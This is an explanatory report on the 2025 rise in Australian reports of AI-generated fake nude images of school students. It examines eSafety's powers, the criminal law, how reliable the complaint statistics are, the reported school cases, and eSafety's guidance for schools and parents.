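# The 2025 rise in Australian reports of deepfake intimate images of minors

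## Background: nudify services, the regulator and the law

On 27 June 2025 eSafety, Australia's independent regulator for online safety, announced a sharp rise in reports from people under 18 about digitally altered intimate images. This category includes older kinds of photo editing as well as deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to falsely show a real person. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, linked the rise to "nudify" services, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photos. She wrote to education ministers asking them to make sure schools followed child-protection law and their duties to report abuse, and warned that schools were not always reporting criminal allegations to the police.

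### What a nudify service does

A nudify service is an app or website that uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. It relies on an image model, which is software that has learned from a very large number of pictures how bodies, skin and light usually look. The model keeps the person's face and generates an unclothed body around it. The body is invented, because the photo doesn't show what is under the clothes, but classmates will recognise the face. One photo is enough, according to Inman Grant, and the result arrives in seconds.

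People could fake a nude photo long before generative AI, but a convincing one took editing software, practice and time. A nudify service does that work for the user. In eSafety's *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement*, Inman Grant told a committee examining a 2024 bill on sexual deepfakes that there were thousands of these apps, many of them free and usable by anyone with a smartphone. She added that the results were becoming hard to tell from real photos with the naked eye. In SBS's *'A crisis': Urgent warning to Australian schools over 'nudify' apps*, Asher Flynn, a criminologist at Monash University, similarly pointed to a spread of "user-friendly" tools and to a growing sense that making deepfakes is normal.

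Inman Grant also told the senators that she found it hard to think of an innocent purpose for these apps. They differ in this from general image software, which people can misuse but mostly do not. Australian law later adopted this distinction.

### The regulator

The eSafety Commissioner is an independent statutory office holder, and "eSafety" refers to both the person and the office. The staff come from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator (ACMA and eSafety Commissioner, *Annual report 2024–25*). Inman Grant was still commissioner in October 2026, though *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement for Duty of Care bill* (McConvey, 2026) described her as outgoing.

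Most of eSafety's powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021, which commenced in January 2022. Its work on intimate images began earlier. Burton, Minihan and Nicholas, in *Regulating image-based abuse*, studied its reporting and removal scheme from 2018 to 2023 and call eSafety the first government agency to run a dedicated one. eSafety is not a police force and cannot lay criminal charges.

### Three routes after an incident

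A student who finds a fake nude of herself being shared can complain to eSafety, which tries to get the image taken down. She or her school can also go to the police, who can investigate whoever made or shared it. eSafety can also act against the company whose service produced it. All three can happen at the same time, and eSafety says it often works in parallel with police.

Students can report deepfake intimate images to eSafety's image-based abuse scheme. eSafety's *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025) defines image-based abuse as sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image online without the consent of the person shown. Deepfakes are covered because an image need only "appear to show" private parts or private activity. A person under 18 cannot legally consent to the sharing, so a classmate cannot use her agreement as a defence. A student can complain without knowing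 who posted the image and without first complaining to the platform. A parent or guardian can complain for a child under 16, while 16- and 17-year-olds normally have to complain themselves or authorise someone else to do it.

eSafety usually begins with an informal request to the platform, because it has found that this gets material down faster than formal action. If a platform has a history of ignoring such requests, eSafety can go straight to a removal notice, which gives the recipient 24 hours to take all reasonable steps to remove the image. The notice can go to the platform, to the company hosting the material or to the person who posted it. Under the January 2025 guidance, an individual who ignored one faced a civil penalty of up to 500 penalty units (the unit in which Commonwealth law sets fines), and a company up to five times as much. eSafety can also give the person who shared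 the image a remedial direction, for example an order to delete it from a phone.

eSafety puts its success rate at "up to 98 per cent" in image-based abuse cases. That is the regulator's own figure, it covers the scheme as a whole, and the "up to" leaves room for worse results in some kinds of case. The scheme also has gaps that matter in a school. It depends on someone posting the image or threatening to post it, so a fake that a student makes and keeps falls outside. A removal notice clears a post from a service but does nothing about copies that other students have already saved. Timing matters as well. Platforms and hotlines block known abuse images by matching digital fingerprints, called hashes, and as Inman Grant told the Senate committee, a newly generated image has no fingerprint until somebody reports it.

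Where removal is not enough, eSafety can take a person to court for a civil penalty, even if no criminal charge is laid. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting intimate deepfakes of several high-profile Australian women, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning deepfake image-based abuse on online platforms*. eSafety had filed the case almost two years earlier, in October 2023.

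Only the police route can lead to a conviction. eSafety tells people to report criminal allegations to local police first and then to eSafety, and it also refers serious matters to law enforcement itself. But Inman Grant told the Senate committee that many victims who use eSafety's complaint schemes just want the image removed, and that Australia would not "arrest our way out" of the problem.

eSafety is also responsible for action against the service, but it acts under rules for the online industry, not the complaint scheme, and the student is not a party. Members of the public can tell eSafety that a service is breaking a rule, though eSafety does not settle individual disputes this way. The possible penalties are far larger, up to A$49.5 million per breach. eSafety has already used the rules to formally warn a company whose services Australian students had used on their peers. Successful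 action can stop a service from producing more images, but it does not take down those already in circulation.

### The criminal law

The main national offences are in the Criminal Code, and the Federal Register of Legislation's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026) gives the text in force on 18 February 2026. The Code uses the term "child abuse material", which includes child sexual exploitation material and depictions of cruelty. The definition in section 473.1 covers a "representation of a person" who is, or appears to be, under 18. The material must show a sexual pose or sexual activity, or have as its dominant characteristic the depiction of sexual organs, the anal region or female breasts for a sexual purpose. In each case, reasonable persons would also have to regard the depiction as offensive. The definition does not require a camera to have recorded the scene. Because it covers anyone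 who *is* under 18, a fake nude of a student under that age does not seem to fall outside it just because the model generated an adult-looking body.

Three offences follow, each with a maximum of 15 years in prison:

- Section 474.22 covers using a phone or internet service to access, share or solicit the material, or to have it sent to oneself.
- Section 474.22A covers possessing material obtained that way.
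- Section 474.23 covers producing, supplying, obtaining or possessing material with the intention that someone use it in a section 474.22 offence.

eSafety's June 2025 release put the position more simply: creating an intimate image of someone under 18 is illegal, and that includes creating it with AI. As a warning to parents this is sound, but the Commonwealth law is a little narrower. Making the image is an offence under section 474.23 only if the maker intends it for use over a phone or internet service. In practice the gap is small where the tool is online, since a student who receives the finished image from a website has, on a plain reading, already had it sent to himself. The removal scheme also uses a wider idea of an intimate image than the Code does. It includes private parts covered by underwear, for instance, so eSafety may be able to remove a picture that would not support a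 charge.

State offences apply whether or not the internet was used. In New South Wales, section 91H of the Crimes Act 1900 makes it an offence to produce, disseminate or possess child abuse material. The state has since legislated specifically on deepfakes. *Image-based abuse*, a guide from the mobile phone industry association AMTA, describes a ban on creating and distributing sexually explicit deepfakes.

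The suspect in a school case is often a child too. As a safeguard, section 474.24C of the Code requires the Attorney-General's consent before proceedings for a child abuse material offence can begin against someone who was under 18 at the time of the alleged offence. Police can still arrest and charge the young person before consent is given.

People who run services face a separate offence. Section 474.23A carries up to 20 years in prison for creating, maintaining or promoting an electronic service with the intention that people use it to commit child abuse material offences. That intention is difficult to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that the operator meant the service to be used for child abuse material, not just that users uploaded children's photos.

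The deepfake offence that Parliament passed in 2024, section 474.17A, applies only where the person shown is, or appears to be, 18 or older. A note to the section directs readers to the child abuse material offences for anyone younger. Section 474.17A punishes transmitting sexual material of an adult, whether real or AI-made, when the sender knows that the adult does not consent or is reckless about it. The maximum penalty is six years, or seven if the sender also made the image. Making an image without transmitting it is not an offence under this section. For images of minors, consent is irrelevant, and possession or production can be a crime even if nobody shares the image.

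### Two kinds of industry rule

The rules that eSafety uses against services are codes and standards. Industry bodies draft a code for their part of the online industry, and eSafety registers it if it meets the requirements of the Online Safety Act. If it does not, eSafety can write a standard instead. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* lists eight parts of the industry, including social media, search engines, app stores and "designated internet services", a broad group that includes websites.

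Six codes and two standards deal with unlawful material. They cover what eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* describes as the most seriously harmful content, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. The standard for designated internet services is the most relevant to nudify websites. According to eSafety, the standards require high-risk AI tools, including nudify apps, to have safeguards against misuse for child exploitation, and they also apply to the online libraries that distribute such tools. The register lists both standards as in effect from 22 December 2024, while the June 2025 release described them as coming into "full effect this week".

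Nine further codes aim to keep children away from pornography and other age-restricted material that adults may lawfully see. Three took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026. They require age checks, but eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says they do not stop adults from accessing legal material. *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025), by the law firm HSF Kramer, includes simulated pornography such as deepfakes in the content the codes cover.

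A nudify service can therefore comply with one set of rules and breach the other. A website that admits only verified adults may satisfy the age-restricted codes but still breach the unlawful-material standard, because an adult could upload a child's photo and get a sexual image back. A website that reliably refuses photos of children may meet the standard but breach the codes if it lets children use it on photos of adults.

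Neither set of rules bans nudify services as such. Parliament moved closer to a ban in November 2026, when it passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). By December, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, eSafety could use removal and blocking notices against any app or website whose main purpose or main use is making fake nudes. Under that test, eSafety does not have to show that anyone used the service on a child. The September 2026 draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), provided for the repeal of the codes and standards 12 months after the bill became law. If the final Act kept that timetable, they will remain in force until late 2027.

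## What the report figures show

### The June 2025 comparison

eSafety based its June 2025 warning on the claim that reports from people under 18 about digitally altered intimate images had "more than doubled in the past 18 months" compared with "the total number of reports received in the seven years prior". It published no counts for either period with the claim. Four in five of these reports involved the targeting of females.

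The claim has two possible meanings. eSafety may have meant that it received more than twice as many reports in the 18 months as in the previous seven years. In that case, the average monthly rate rose to more than 9.3 times its earlier level (2 × 84/18, since seven years is 84 months). Or it may have meant that its running total had more than doubled, which only requires more reports in the 18 months than in the seven years. In that case, the monthly rate rose to more than 4.6 times its earlier level (84/18). The first meaning is closer to the wording, since eSafety compared the recent reports with a total. The second fits the verb better, because a running total is the kind of figure that doubles "in" 18 months.

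News reports presented the comparison in different ways. *Australian govt warns of increase in AI-generated intimate images of children* (2025), a Xinhua story in China Daily, used the first meaning, that there were twice as many reports in 18 months as in the previous seven years combined. AAP's *Girls targeted as numbers of deepfake images double* and SBS left out the seven years and described a doubling over 18 months. Inman Grant described it the same way in October 2025, as quoted by Scott and Bita in *Deepfake images app risks 'harm on steroids'*. Most readers would take a doubling over 18 months to mean that reports were arriving about twice as fast as before. If the original comparison is right, they were arriving at least four times as fast as the earlier average.

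Both multiples depend on when the count began. The seven years before January 2024 began in January 2017, but Burton, Minihan and Nicholas's study of the scheme covers only 2018 onwards. If people could not report until the start of 2018, the baseline is 72 months long and the multiples drop to 8 and 4.

A bigger weakness is that the baseline includes years when nudify services were rare or did not exist. Reports may already have been climbing in 2022 and 2023, in which case the recent rate could be nine times the seven-year average but only two or three times the 2023 rate. The comparison supports the claim that these reports became much more common, but it can't show when the rise happened or how fast reports were increasing by mid-2025.

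### The counts behind the claim

A count of reports involving under-18s would resolve most of this uncertainty, but eSafety's 2024–25 annual report does not include one. Neither do the yearly complaint figures eSafety released under freedom-of-information (FOI) law or its February 2026 brief for Senate estimates, the hearings at which senators question government agencies. A search did not find the 2025–26 annual report, which might include such a count.

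The available counts combine all ages. The Australian Communications and Media Authority and eSafety Commissioner recorded 52 complaints under "digitally altered intimate images" from July 2024 to June 2025. The Senate brief in eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) lists 55 for July to December 2025, up from 25 in the same months of 2024. Subtracting 25 from 52 leaves 27 for January to June 2025, so the half-yearly counts are 25, 27 and 55, assuming that eSafety applied the category in the same way throughout.

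Reports barely increased over the last 12 months of the period covered by the June announcement, then doubled in the next six months. This is not quite the pattern the announcement suggests. Reports from under-18s might have risen earlier while reports from adults fell, but the published figures can't show that. The later jump is probably not due to chance alone. If 82 reports arrived independently and at a steady rate, a split as uneven as 27 and 55 would occur about three times in a thousand. But these reports are not fully independent, because one incident at a school can produce several.

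The all-ages counts also set a rough upper limit on the June figures. If eSafety drew its claim from this same category and received no more than 25 reports in the first half of 2024, the 18-month total for under-18s would be at most 77, even if every report came from a child. The total for the previous seven years would be below 39 on the first meaning and below 77 on the second, or at most about 11 a year nationwide. With numbers this low, one report each from 20 girls at a single school could change the multiple considerably.

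In July 2026 eSafety said it had seen "twice as many reports from under-18s" about these images "last year". It again gave no counts, and "last year" could mean the calendar year 2025 or a financial year. If the statement means that reports doubled from one year to the next, it is consistent with the all-ages rise from 25 to 55. Doubling is a much smaller increase than either reading of the June claim, but the two statements do not conflict, because the July statement compares neighbouring years and the June claim compares 18 months with a long-term average.

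### Total reports fell, then rose

Reports of image-based abuse as a whole were falling while eSafety was warning of a surge in deepfakes. The scheme received 6,596 complaints across all ages in 2024–25, which the annual report describes as a 9% decrease, although that percentage is unreliable. The two trends are compatible because a few dozen deepfake reports hardly affect a total in the thousands.

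The annual report lists 7,270 complaints for 2023–24, while the figures eSafety released under FOI law list 7,570. The two documents count different things. The FOI table separates complaints from objection notices, which are a second way to object to an intimate image being online, and shows how many of each eSafety treated as valid. Adding the columns together explains most of the differences.

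| Year | Complaints received | Complaints plus objection notices, all | Complaints plus objection notices, valid only | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 4,589 | 4,609 | 4,169 | 4,169 |
| 2022–23 | 9,765 | 9,819 | 9,060 | 9,060 |
| 2023–24 | 7,570 | 7,872 | 7,260 | 7,270 |
| 2024–25 | 6,279 | 6,596 | 5,920 | 6,596 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,930 | 4,184 | 3,840 | not covered |

For the first three years, the annual report's figure matches the number of valid reports, apart from a difference of 10 in 2023–24. For 2024–25, it matches the number of all reports received, valid or not. The 9% decrease therefore compares all reports in 2024–25 with only valid reports from the year before. When the same measure is used for both years, all reports received fell by about 16% and valid reports by about 18%.

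eSafety's image-based abuse scheme received 3,843 reports in the second half of 2025, 34% more than a year earlier, according to the agency's Senate brief. Reports of digitally altered images rose by 120% over the same period but made up only 1.4% of the total. In October 2025, Inman Grant told Scott and Bita that deepfakes were "a small proportion" of image-based abuse reports but "just the tip of the iceberg".

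### Why 52 may be too low

The 52 complaints were 0.9% of valid reports in 2024–25. The largest category, with 2,852 complaints (48%), was threatened sharing for sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to share an intimate image unless the victim pays or meets another demand. Another 472 complaints were classed as "posted online" and 360 as "peer group sharing (under 18s)".

These labels describe different aspects of a case. "Digitally altered" is about how someone made the image, "posted online" about where it went, and "sexual extortion" about what the offender wanted. A fake nude that a boy sends to a class group chat fits both "digitally altered" and "peer group sharing".

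According to the annual report, some complaints fall into more than one category, but most seem to have received a single label. The categories add up to about 5,800, slightly fewer than the 5,920 valid reports, whereas widespread double-counting would have pushed the sum above the total. A deepfake filed under "peer group sharing" is therefore probably not among the 52. If one in 20 of the peer-sharing complaints involved a deepfake, including them would add 18 cases and raise the deepfake count by about a third.

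The same problem affects the trend. As deepfakes became better known, the people filling in or sorting reports may have become more likely to choose the "digitally altered" label for cases they would once have put in another category. Relabelling could therefore account for part of the rise from 25 to 55, but the published tables don't show how much.

The labels also don't show which tool was used to make an image. In the Senate brief, eSafety said that nudify apps "or more recently AI tools" commonly produce this type of content, which supports the link it draws between the reports and nudify services. But that is the regulator's description of its cases, and no published count separates images made with a nudify service from those made with ordinary editing software.

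### Who the reports are about

Males accounted for 58% of reports across the image-based abuse scheme in 2024–25 and females for 40%. But eSafety said that four in five under-18 reports of digitally altered images involved the targeting of females. The difference comes largely from sexual extortion. eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion* counts more than 3,300 such reports in 2025, 86% of them from males. If that share also held for the 2,852 sexual extortion complaints in 2024–25, males made only about a third of the remaining reports. The scheme's overall figures mostly describe young men whom scammers have blackmailed for money and are a poor guide to fake nudes in schools.

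The figures don't make clear whose age they record. The June 2025 claim concerned reports *from* people under 18, which Xinhua wrongly described as reports of images *of* children. When a parent complains for a child, eSafety did not explain whether it counts the report by the parent's age or the child's. If it used the parent's, the claim left out younger victims whose parents reported for them. In the annual report's age chart, about a quarter of image-based abuse reports fall under 18, but the chart's title doesn't specify whose age it shows, although the matching chart for cyberbullying refers to the "target".

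### From reports to incidents

The number of reports also differs from the number of incidents, because one fake image can lead to several reports and a folder of fakes of 30 girls can lead to none. The trend in reports depends partly on the share of victims who report. If that share rose from one in 100 to two in 100, reports would double with no change in the number of victims.

This share may have grown. Monthly visitors to eSafety's main website rose from 190,000 in 2023 to an average of 850,000 in 2024–25. In its annual report, eSafety attributed a 26% rise in cyberbullying complaints partly to growing awareness of its role. How much awareness rose is unknown, because eSafety took its first repeatable measure only in April 2025, when 38% of Australians aged 16 and over recognised the regulator after being told its name and role.

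General awareness doesn't explain the deepfake figures well, because it should have increased reports of every kind of image-based abuse, and in 2024–25 those fell. Publicity about deepfakes in particular is a more serious rival explanation, especially for the second half of 2025. eSafety opened that period with a national warning, a new guide for schools and two months of webinars on the subject. If the campaign worked, one would expect a jump in reports straight afterwards, whether or not students were making more images.

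Incidents are almost certainly far underreported. Inman Grant said in June 2025 that eSafety suspected it was not seeing "the whole picture", and that school leaders had described deepfake incidents as increasingly frequent. She called this evidence anecdotal. By October she said that incidents occurred at least once a week in Australian schools. ABC News' *Deepfake image-based abuse happening at least once a week in schools* (2025) attributed that figure to eSafety data in its headline. The 52 complaints of 2024–25 also average one a week. This may be a coincidence, since the complaints cover all ages and do not show whether a school was involved, but it is a reason not to treat the weekly figure as separate evidence until eSafety explains its source. In 2026 the regulator told a federal inquiry into AI that incidents of teenage boys making sexual deepfakes of girls were increasing. The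 Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) covered the evidence but included no count.

Some cases reach eSafety through other reporting schemes. Anyone who comes across a fake nude of a 15-year-old can report it to the separate scheme for illegal content. That scheme logged 40,343 items in 2024–25 under child sexual abuse and related activity, but had no category for AI-made images. A student might instead make a cyberbullying complaint, and 23 of those complaints that year were classed as "sexting/revenge porn". According to eSafety, many of the early 2026 reports about anonymous accounts targeting schools came through the adult cyber abuse scheme, though much of that material was not sexual. Other victims go only to the police or their school, tell nobody, or never learn that the image exists.

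### What surveys of young people found

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach people who never reported anything. In the most relevant one, the Australian Cybercrime Observatory surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in early 2026. *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on federal MP Kate Chaney's website, describes the survey as the first population-level estimate of how often AI is involved in the online sexual victimisation of Australian children. At least one in 25 respondents (about 76 people) said that they or a close friend had experienced such victimisation involving AI before turning 18.

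That figure combines respondents' own experiences with those of their friends, and several respondents may have had the same friend in mind, so it is not a rate of victimisation. "Online sexual victimisation involving AI" may also include more than fake nudes. The headline figure of one in four is the share of image-based abuse cases in which AI played a part, not the share of young people affected.

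The gap between the survey and the complaint figures remains wide even if most of the survey's positive answers are discounted. Australia has several hundred thousand people aged 16 to 18. If only a tenth of the positive answers described something that had happened to the respondent, thousands of them would have experienced it before turning 18. eSafety received 52 complaints in its category for digitally altered images in a year, from Australians of all ages. The survey covers several years of childhood and the complaints cover only one year, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap.

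Sexual extortion is similarly underreported to eSafety. A 2025 study by eSafety and the Australian Institute of Criminology found that 11.3% of Australians aged 16 to 18 had experienced it, according to Xinhua's *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (2026), which would be tens of thousands of people. In 2024–25 the image-based abuse scheme received 541 complaints under its two categories for demands made to children, 431 about money and 110 about images. Some victims will have gone to the police instead, and the survey again covers more than one year. But most victims still don't appear in eSafety's figures, even though being threatened gives them an urgent reason to seek help. A girl whose classmates are passing around a fake nude may have less reason to contact a national regulator, particularly if her school is already dealing with it.

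Neither survey can confirm the rise that eSafety announced. The Observatory's study gives a first estimate of how common the abuse is, but it has no earlier round for comparison, so it cannot show how quickly the abuse grew. The complaint counts remain the main published evidence for the trend.

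## How the images spread in schools and what schools are told to do

### From an ordinary photo to a group chat

A deepfake incident usually begins with a photo that is already online. *Deepfake damage in schools*, an advisory that the regulator eSafety published for parents and schools in June 2025, lists selfies, school photos and social media posts as typical source material. In July 2026 eSafety added school websites, staff members' accounts, and photos or videos taken without consent. A girl can therefore become a target without ever having sent anyone an intimate picture.

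The images often spread through channels that adults can't see. Shahriar Kaisar, who studies generative AI at RMIT University, told SBS that adults have an especially hard time seeing what students share on messaging apps.

Ciccarelli (2026), writing for the news site Mamamia, reported a Victorian student's account of how a fake nude of her spread. Someone took a bikini selfie from her Instagram account and edited it with an ordinary blemish-removal tool, not a nudify service. The picture was then sent to a whole school bus by AirDrop, Apple's feature for sharing files between nearby phones. The girl, then 16, heard about it from another student on her way to class and had to search for a copy until lunchtime. She thought the edit was too crude to fool anyone, but a boy who sent her a screenshot treated it as a real leaked nude. Sexual rumours and prank calls continued until the end of Year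 12. If students believed such a crude fake, they will have even less reason to doubt one made by a nudify service.

Inman Grant said in June 2025 that nudify apps had been used to humiliate, bully and sexually extort children, and that there were reports of students trading the images for money. eSafety's guide for schools also lists sexual gratification, controlling a partner, and posting the images on pornography sites or dating apps without the victim's knowledge. eSafety hasn't published counts for any of these uses, and the claim about trading rests on unspecified reports. Extortion doesn't require an image, since the threat of making one can be enough to frighten a student.

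Monash criminologist Asher Flynn told SBS that the motives behind these images range from wanting to degrade the target to thinking it is funny, seeking status among peers and being curious about how the process works. A 15-year-old acting out of curiosity may commit the same child abuse material offence as a blackmailer.

Adults may learn of the image late or never. According to eSafety, students stay silent because they expect blame or disbelief, fear losing their devices, or don't know that the regulator can help. Some also fear that adults will go to the police, the school or the media before the students are ready, but eSafety tells schools to go to the police first.

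### The reported cases

The best-known case became public in June 2024 at Bacchus Marsh Grammar, north-west of Melbourne. The principal said someone had taken the faces of 50 girls in Years 9 to 12 from social media and used AI to make obscene images, according to AAP's *Teen arrested after girls targeted in AI photo scandal*. The images allegedly circulated on Snapchat, and police arrested a teenager and released him pending further inquiries, The Nightly's *Bacchus Marsh Grammar* reported. Police later cautioned a 17-year-old boy for allegedly circulating them, according to The Nightly's *Two students suspended after AI-generated nudes of Gladstone Park Secondary College teens*. A caution is a formal warning that generally replaces a charge.

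Eight months later, police investigated a similar incident at Gladstone Park Secondary College, also in Melbourne, which the AI Incident Database dates to 20 February 2025. SBS's *Police investigating 'despicable' alleged deepfake porn images of female students* reported that police believed AI-altered versions of formal photos might affect up to 60 students, and that the school had suspended two Year 11 students. The Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Victoria Police investigate allegations Gladstone Park Secondary College students targeted* reported that detectives did not know at first which platforms had carried the images and asked recipients to come forward.

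eSafety received 52 complaints about digitally altered intimate images nationwide in 2024–25, a figure that includes adults. If the upper estimate is right, more students than that were affected at Gladstone Park. At least eight of them would be missing from the national figure, either because they made no complaint or because eSafety recorded their complaints under another category.

Police investigated sexual deepfakes of students at two Sydney schools in 2025. In January, a senior student at a school in the south-west came under investigation for allegedly making explicit deepfakes of female students. Authorities believed he had made them at home during the holidays, according to Information Age's *Sydney teen allegedly made explicit deepfakes of students*. He allegedly circulated them through fake social media accounts, according to The Independent's *Sydney teenager reported to police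 over deepfake explicit images of female classmates*. In October, the New South Wales education department confirmed that students at a high school in the north-west had received sexual deepfakes of their peers. The department promised "strong disciplinary action" against any student responsible, according to Farid's *Deepfakes of female high school students prompt probe*.

A search found no final outcome for either Sydney case or for the police investigation at Gladstone Park. An online account of a Sydney investigation, published as current news around the start of November 2026, seems to describe the January 2025 case. The details match, and the account links to an October 2025 ABC News article.

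All of these cases reached the police, which is partly why the media covered them, so they don't show how often schools deal with incidents quietly.

### What eSafety asked for in June 2025

Inman Grant believed that some schools were doing this. In her letter, she asked education ministers to make sure that schools followed child-protection legislation and mandatory reporting rules. These rules vary between states and territories, but they require certain professionals, including teachers, to report suspected child abuse, usually to a child-protection agency. She also called on schools to report criminal allegations, including deepfake abuse of students, to the police.

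eSafety cited public information and what it was hearing from the education sector as evidence that this was "not always happening". It named no school and gave no count, so the complaint could describe a handful of schools or most of them. The complaint is plausible, because schools have reputations to protect and may face families who want the matter kept private.

Some schools may also have misunderstood the law, and eSafety's guidance could have contributed. In its June 2025 deepfake guide, eSafety said that creating and distributing sexual deepfakes "can be a criminal offence in some states" for people under 18, but in the accompanying press release it said that creating an intimate image of anyone under 18 was illegal. A principal who read only the guide might have concluded that no crime had occurred in her state. eSafety corrected this in the March 2026 version, which describes the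 conduct as an offence under federal law.

### The steps in the toolkit

The guide belongs to eSafety's Toolkit for Schools, a set of documents on preventing and handling online incidents. The current version, eSafety's *Guide to responding to image-based abuse involving AI deepfakes* (2026), gives the steps in this order:

1. Find out whether the images show students or staff in an intimate or sexual context without consent, and put the safety and wellbeing of everyone involved first.
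2. Inform the principal and choose a member of the leadership team to coordinate the response.
3. Consult the education sector's critical-incident or wellbeing staff where appropriate.
4. Follow school and sector policies.
5. Include the people affected in the response and help them make informed decisions.
6. Collect evidence for police and eSafety, but avoid unnecessary viewing or storage of explicit material. Write down what it shows and where it is.
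7. Report to police and get an event number.
8. Report to eSafety through its online portal. Include the event number if there is one, the evidence, any threats, and whether someone has shared the images without consent.

Schools are told to contact police before eSafety because police can seize devices and conduct interviews. eSafety's scheme doesn't cover a fake that stays on one student's phone, so only police can handle those cases. Describing the image in writing, as in step 6, protects staff as well as the victim, because a teacher who saves a screenshot of a fake nude of a student creates another copy of what may be child abuse material.

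The guide also advises schools to define sexual deepfakes as abuse in their behaviour policies, settle the disciplinary consequences in advance and plan what to tell families. During an incident, the lead should share information only with people who need it, and the school's reputation "should not be the focus of the response". Staff should tell the victim that she is not at fault, offer counselling, and hold the creator accountable while considering "restorative approaches", which usually means getting the offender to face and repair the harm.

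It is unclear how many schools follow these steps. South Australia's Education Standards Board passed the guide on to schools in *E-Safety* (2025) on 28 August 2025, two months after the guide was released. The Australian Communications and Media Authority and eSafety Commissioner counted 26,061 participants in education-sector sessions in 2024–25, but noted that schools' use of the on-demand modules remained voluntary.

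The June 2025 advisory gives parents similar advice. If their child is a target, they should stay calm, avoid saving explicit material, keep a written record, and help the child report to the platform, school, police or eSafety. If their child made the fake, eSafety suggests explaining the consequences and encouraging the child to take responsibility by "deleting the content, apologising, or reporting it". Deleting the file may limit the spread, but it can destroy evidence that police would look for on a seized phone. The advisory doesn't tell parents whether limiting the spread or preserving evidence should come first.

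### What the removal rate leaves out

In June 2025 eSafety claimed a success rate of "up to" 98% in removing the material. By July 2026 it was citing "a 98% success rate in getting it down". The annual report gives a slightly lower figure for 2024–25, more than 96.2%, but that figure measures something different.

The 96.2% success rate covers only cases "where action was finalised", and the report doesn't give the number of such cases. The Australian Communications and Media Authority and eSafety Commissioner explained that success also includes remedial directions and referrals to law enforcement. A case could therefore count as a success if eSafety refers it to police while the image stays online.

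The number of finalised cases may be much smaller than the number of complaints. In 2024–25, 4,636 image-based abuse complaints met the legal threshold, but eSafety sent services only 775 informal notifications about such material, or about one for every six complaints. The ratio is rough because one complaint can lead to several notifications. Many of the remaining complaints probably involved sexual extortion threats with nothing yet posted to remove. The annual report does give the numbers for the cyberbullying scheme. eSafety received 3,406 cyberbullying complaints, but its 90.3% success rate covers only the 848 in which it contacted a platform, 766 of them successfully.

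The annual report states that eSafety did not need to issue formal notices in image-based abuse cases that year, but the freedom-of-information table lists one removal notice and one remedial direction. Either way, nearly all removals depended on platforms cooperating.

The high removal rate is probably a fair guide for a fake nude on a large platform's public page, but it is a poor guide for group chats or AirDrop, where copies stay on students' phones. The annual report says material on services such as Snapchat can disappear before investigators see it, although students may already have copied it. It also identifies overseas pornography and "leak" sites as the biggest obstacles, since many hide their location or have no contact point. The rate also does not show how long removal took or whether the image came back. In July 2026 eSafety told schools to plan for content to reappear through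 screenshots, reposts or new accounts.

### The July 2026 advice on school photos

eSafety gave that warning in a 28 July 2026 advisory on school photos, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026). In the first three months of 2026, eSafety had logged over 100 reports of anonymous accounts targeting schools or their staff. The pictures nearly always came from the schools' own websites or social media pages.

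eSafety's *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat* describes AI-generated dance videos, face swaps, memes and invented stories about principals and teachers, much of it on TikTok and Instagram. The regulator often suspected current or former students of running the accounts. Reports of this material should not be added to the figures for fake nudes of students. The release also mentions "a significant number" of recent school cases involving AI-generated child sexual exploitation material, but gives no figure.

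eSafety advised schools to ask what a photo adds before posting it, check that consent is current, and leave out names or other details that identify a child. Schools could also crop images, photograph students from a distance, share photos in closed groups and remove old posts. If someone misuses an image, they should collect evidence safely, report the content, tell families about the incident in general terms and watch for new copies.

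This advice fits the staff accounts well, because their source material came mostly from schools. It would have helped less at Bacchus Marsh, where the faces came from the girls' own social media. eSafety acknowledges that posting fewer photos reduces the risk but does not remove it. eSafety's legal powers are weaker against the non-sexual fakes. A dance video that humiliates a teacher may not meet the threshold for adult cyber abuse. If it doesn't, the school has to rely on the platform's rules, its own discipline or legal advice.

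In October 2026 eSafety told the federal AI inquiry that it had helped roll out a "school-based reporting system" for incidents in which teenage boys make and share sexual deepfakes of girls, according to The Queenslander. The Queenslander did not explain who reports to whom, which schools take part or whether reporting is compulsory. If the system records every incident in the same way, it could provide a count of incidents, which eSafety's complaint data can't.

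### Police or education

Inman Grant wants schools to report criminal allegations to the police. The main argument for doing so is that police can seize devices and interview people, as eSafety's guide points out. A school that questions a boy itself may never learn how many images he made or who else has them, and it also has an interest in finding that the problem was small.

The harm is serious enough to justify that step. Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a victim in the first prosecution under Australia's 2024 laws on adult deepfakes told a court that the images "were fake, but the impact they had is painfully real". She had first seen her altered graduation photo on a pornographic website. The offender, who was 18 at the time, had pleaded guilty and was awaiting sentence. The 17-year-old in the Bacchus Marsh investigation received a caution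 instead of going to court, but the conduct in the two cases also differed, as the older offender had spread material across several X accounts and admitted harassment offences.

Others put more weight on education. Kaisar supported regulation but told SBS that "the more important thing" was raising students' awareness and ethical understanding of technology. In *When seeing isn't believing* (Bowman, 2025), the media scholar Michael Dezuanni also argues for media literacy and for schools to adopt policies before an incident occurs. In *Big tech and porn platforms are the real perpetrators behind 'sickening' deepfakes*, McKibbin, Isobe and Kuruppu (2024) call the Bacchus Marsh images child sexual abuse but blame technology companies and pornography platforms more than the boy. On that view, punishing one student does not address the cause of further incidents.

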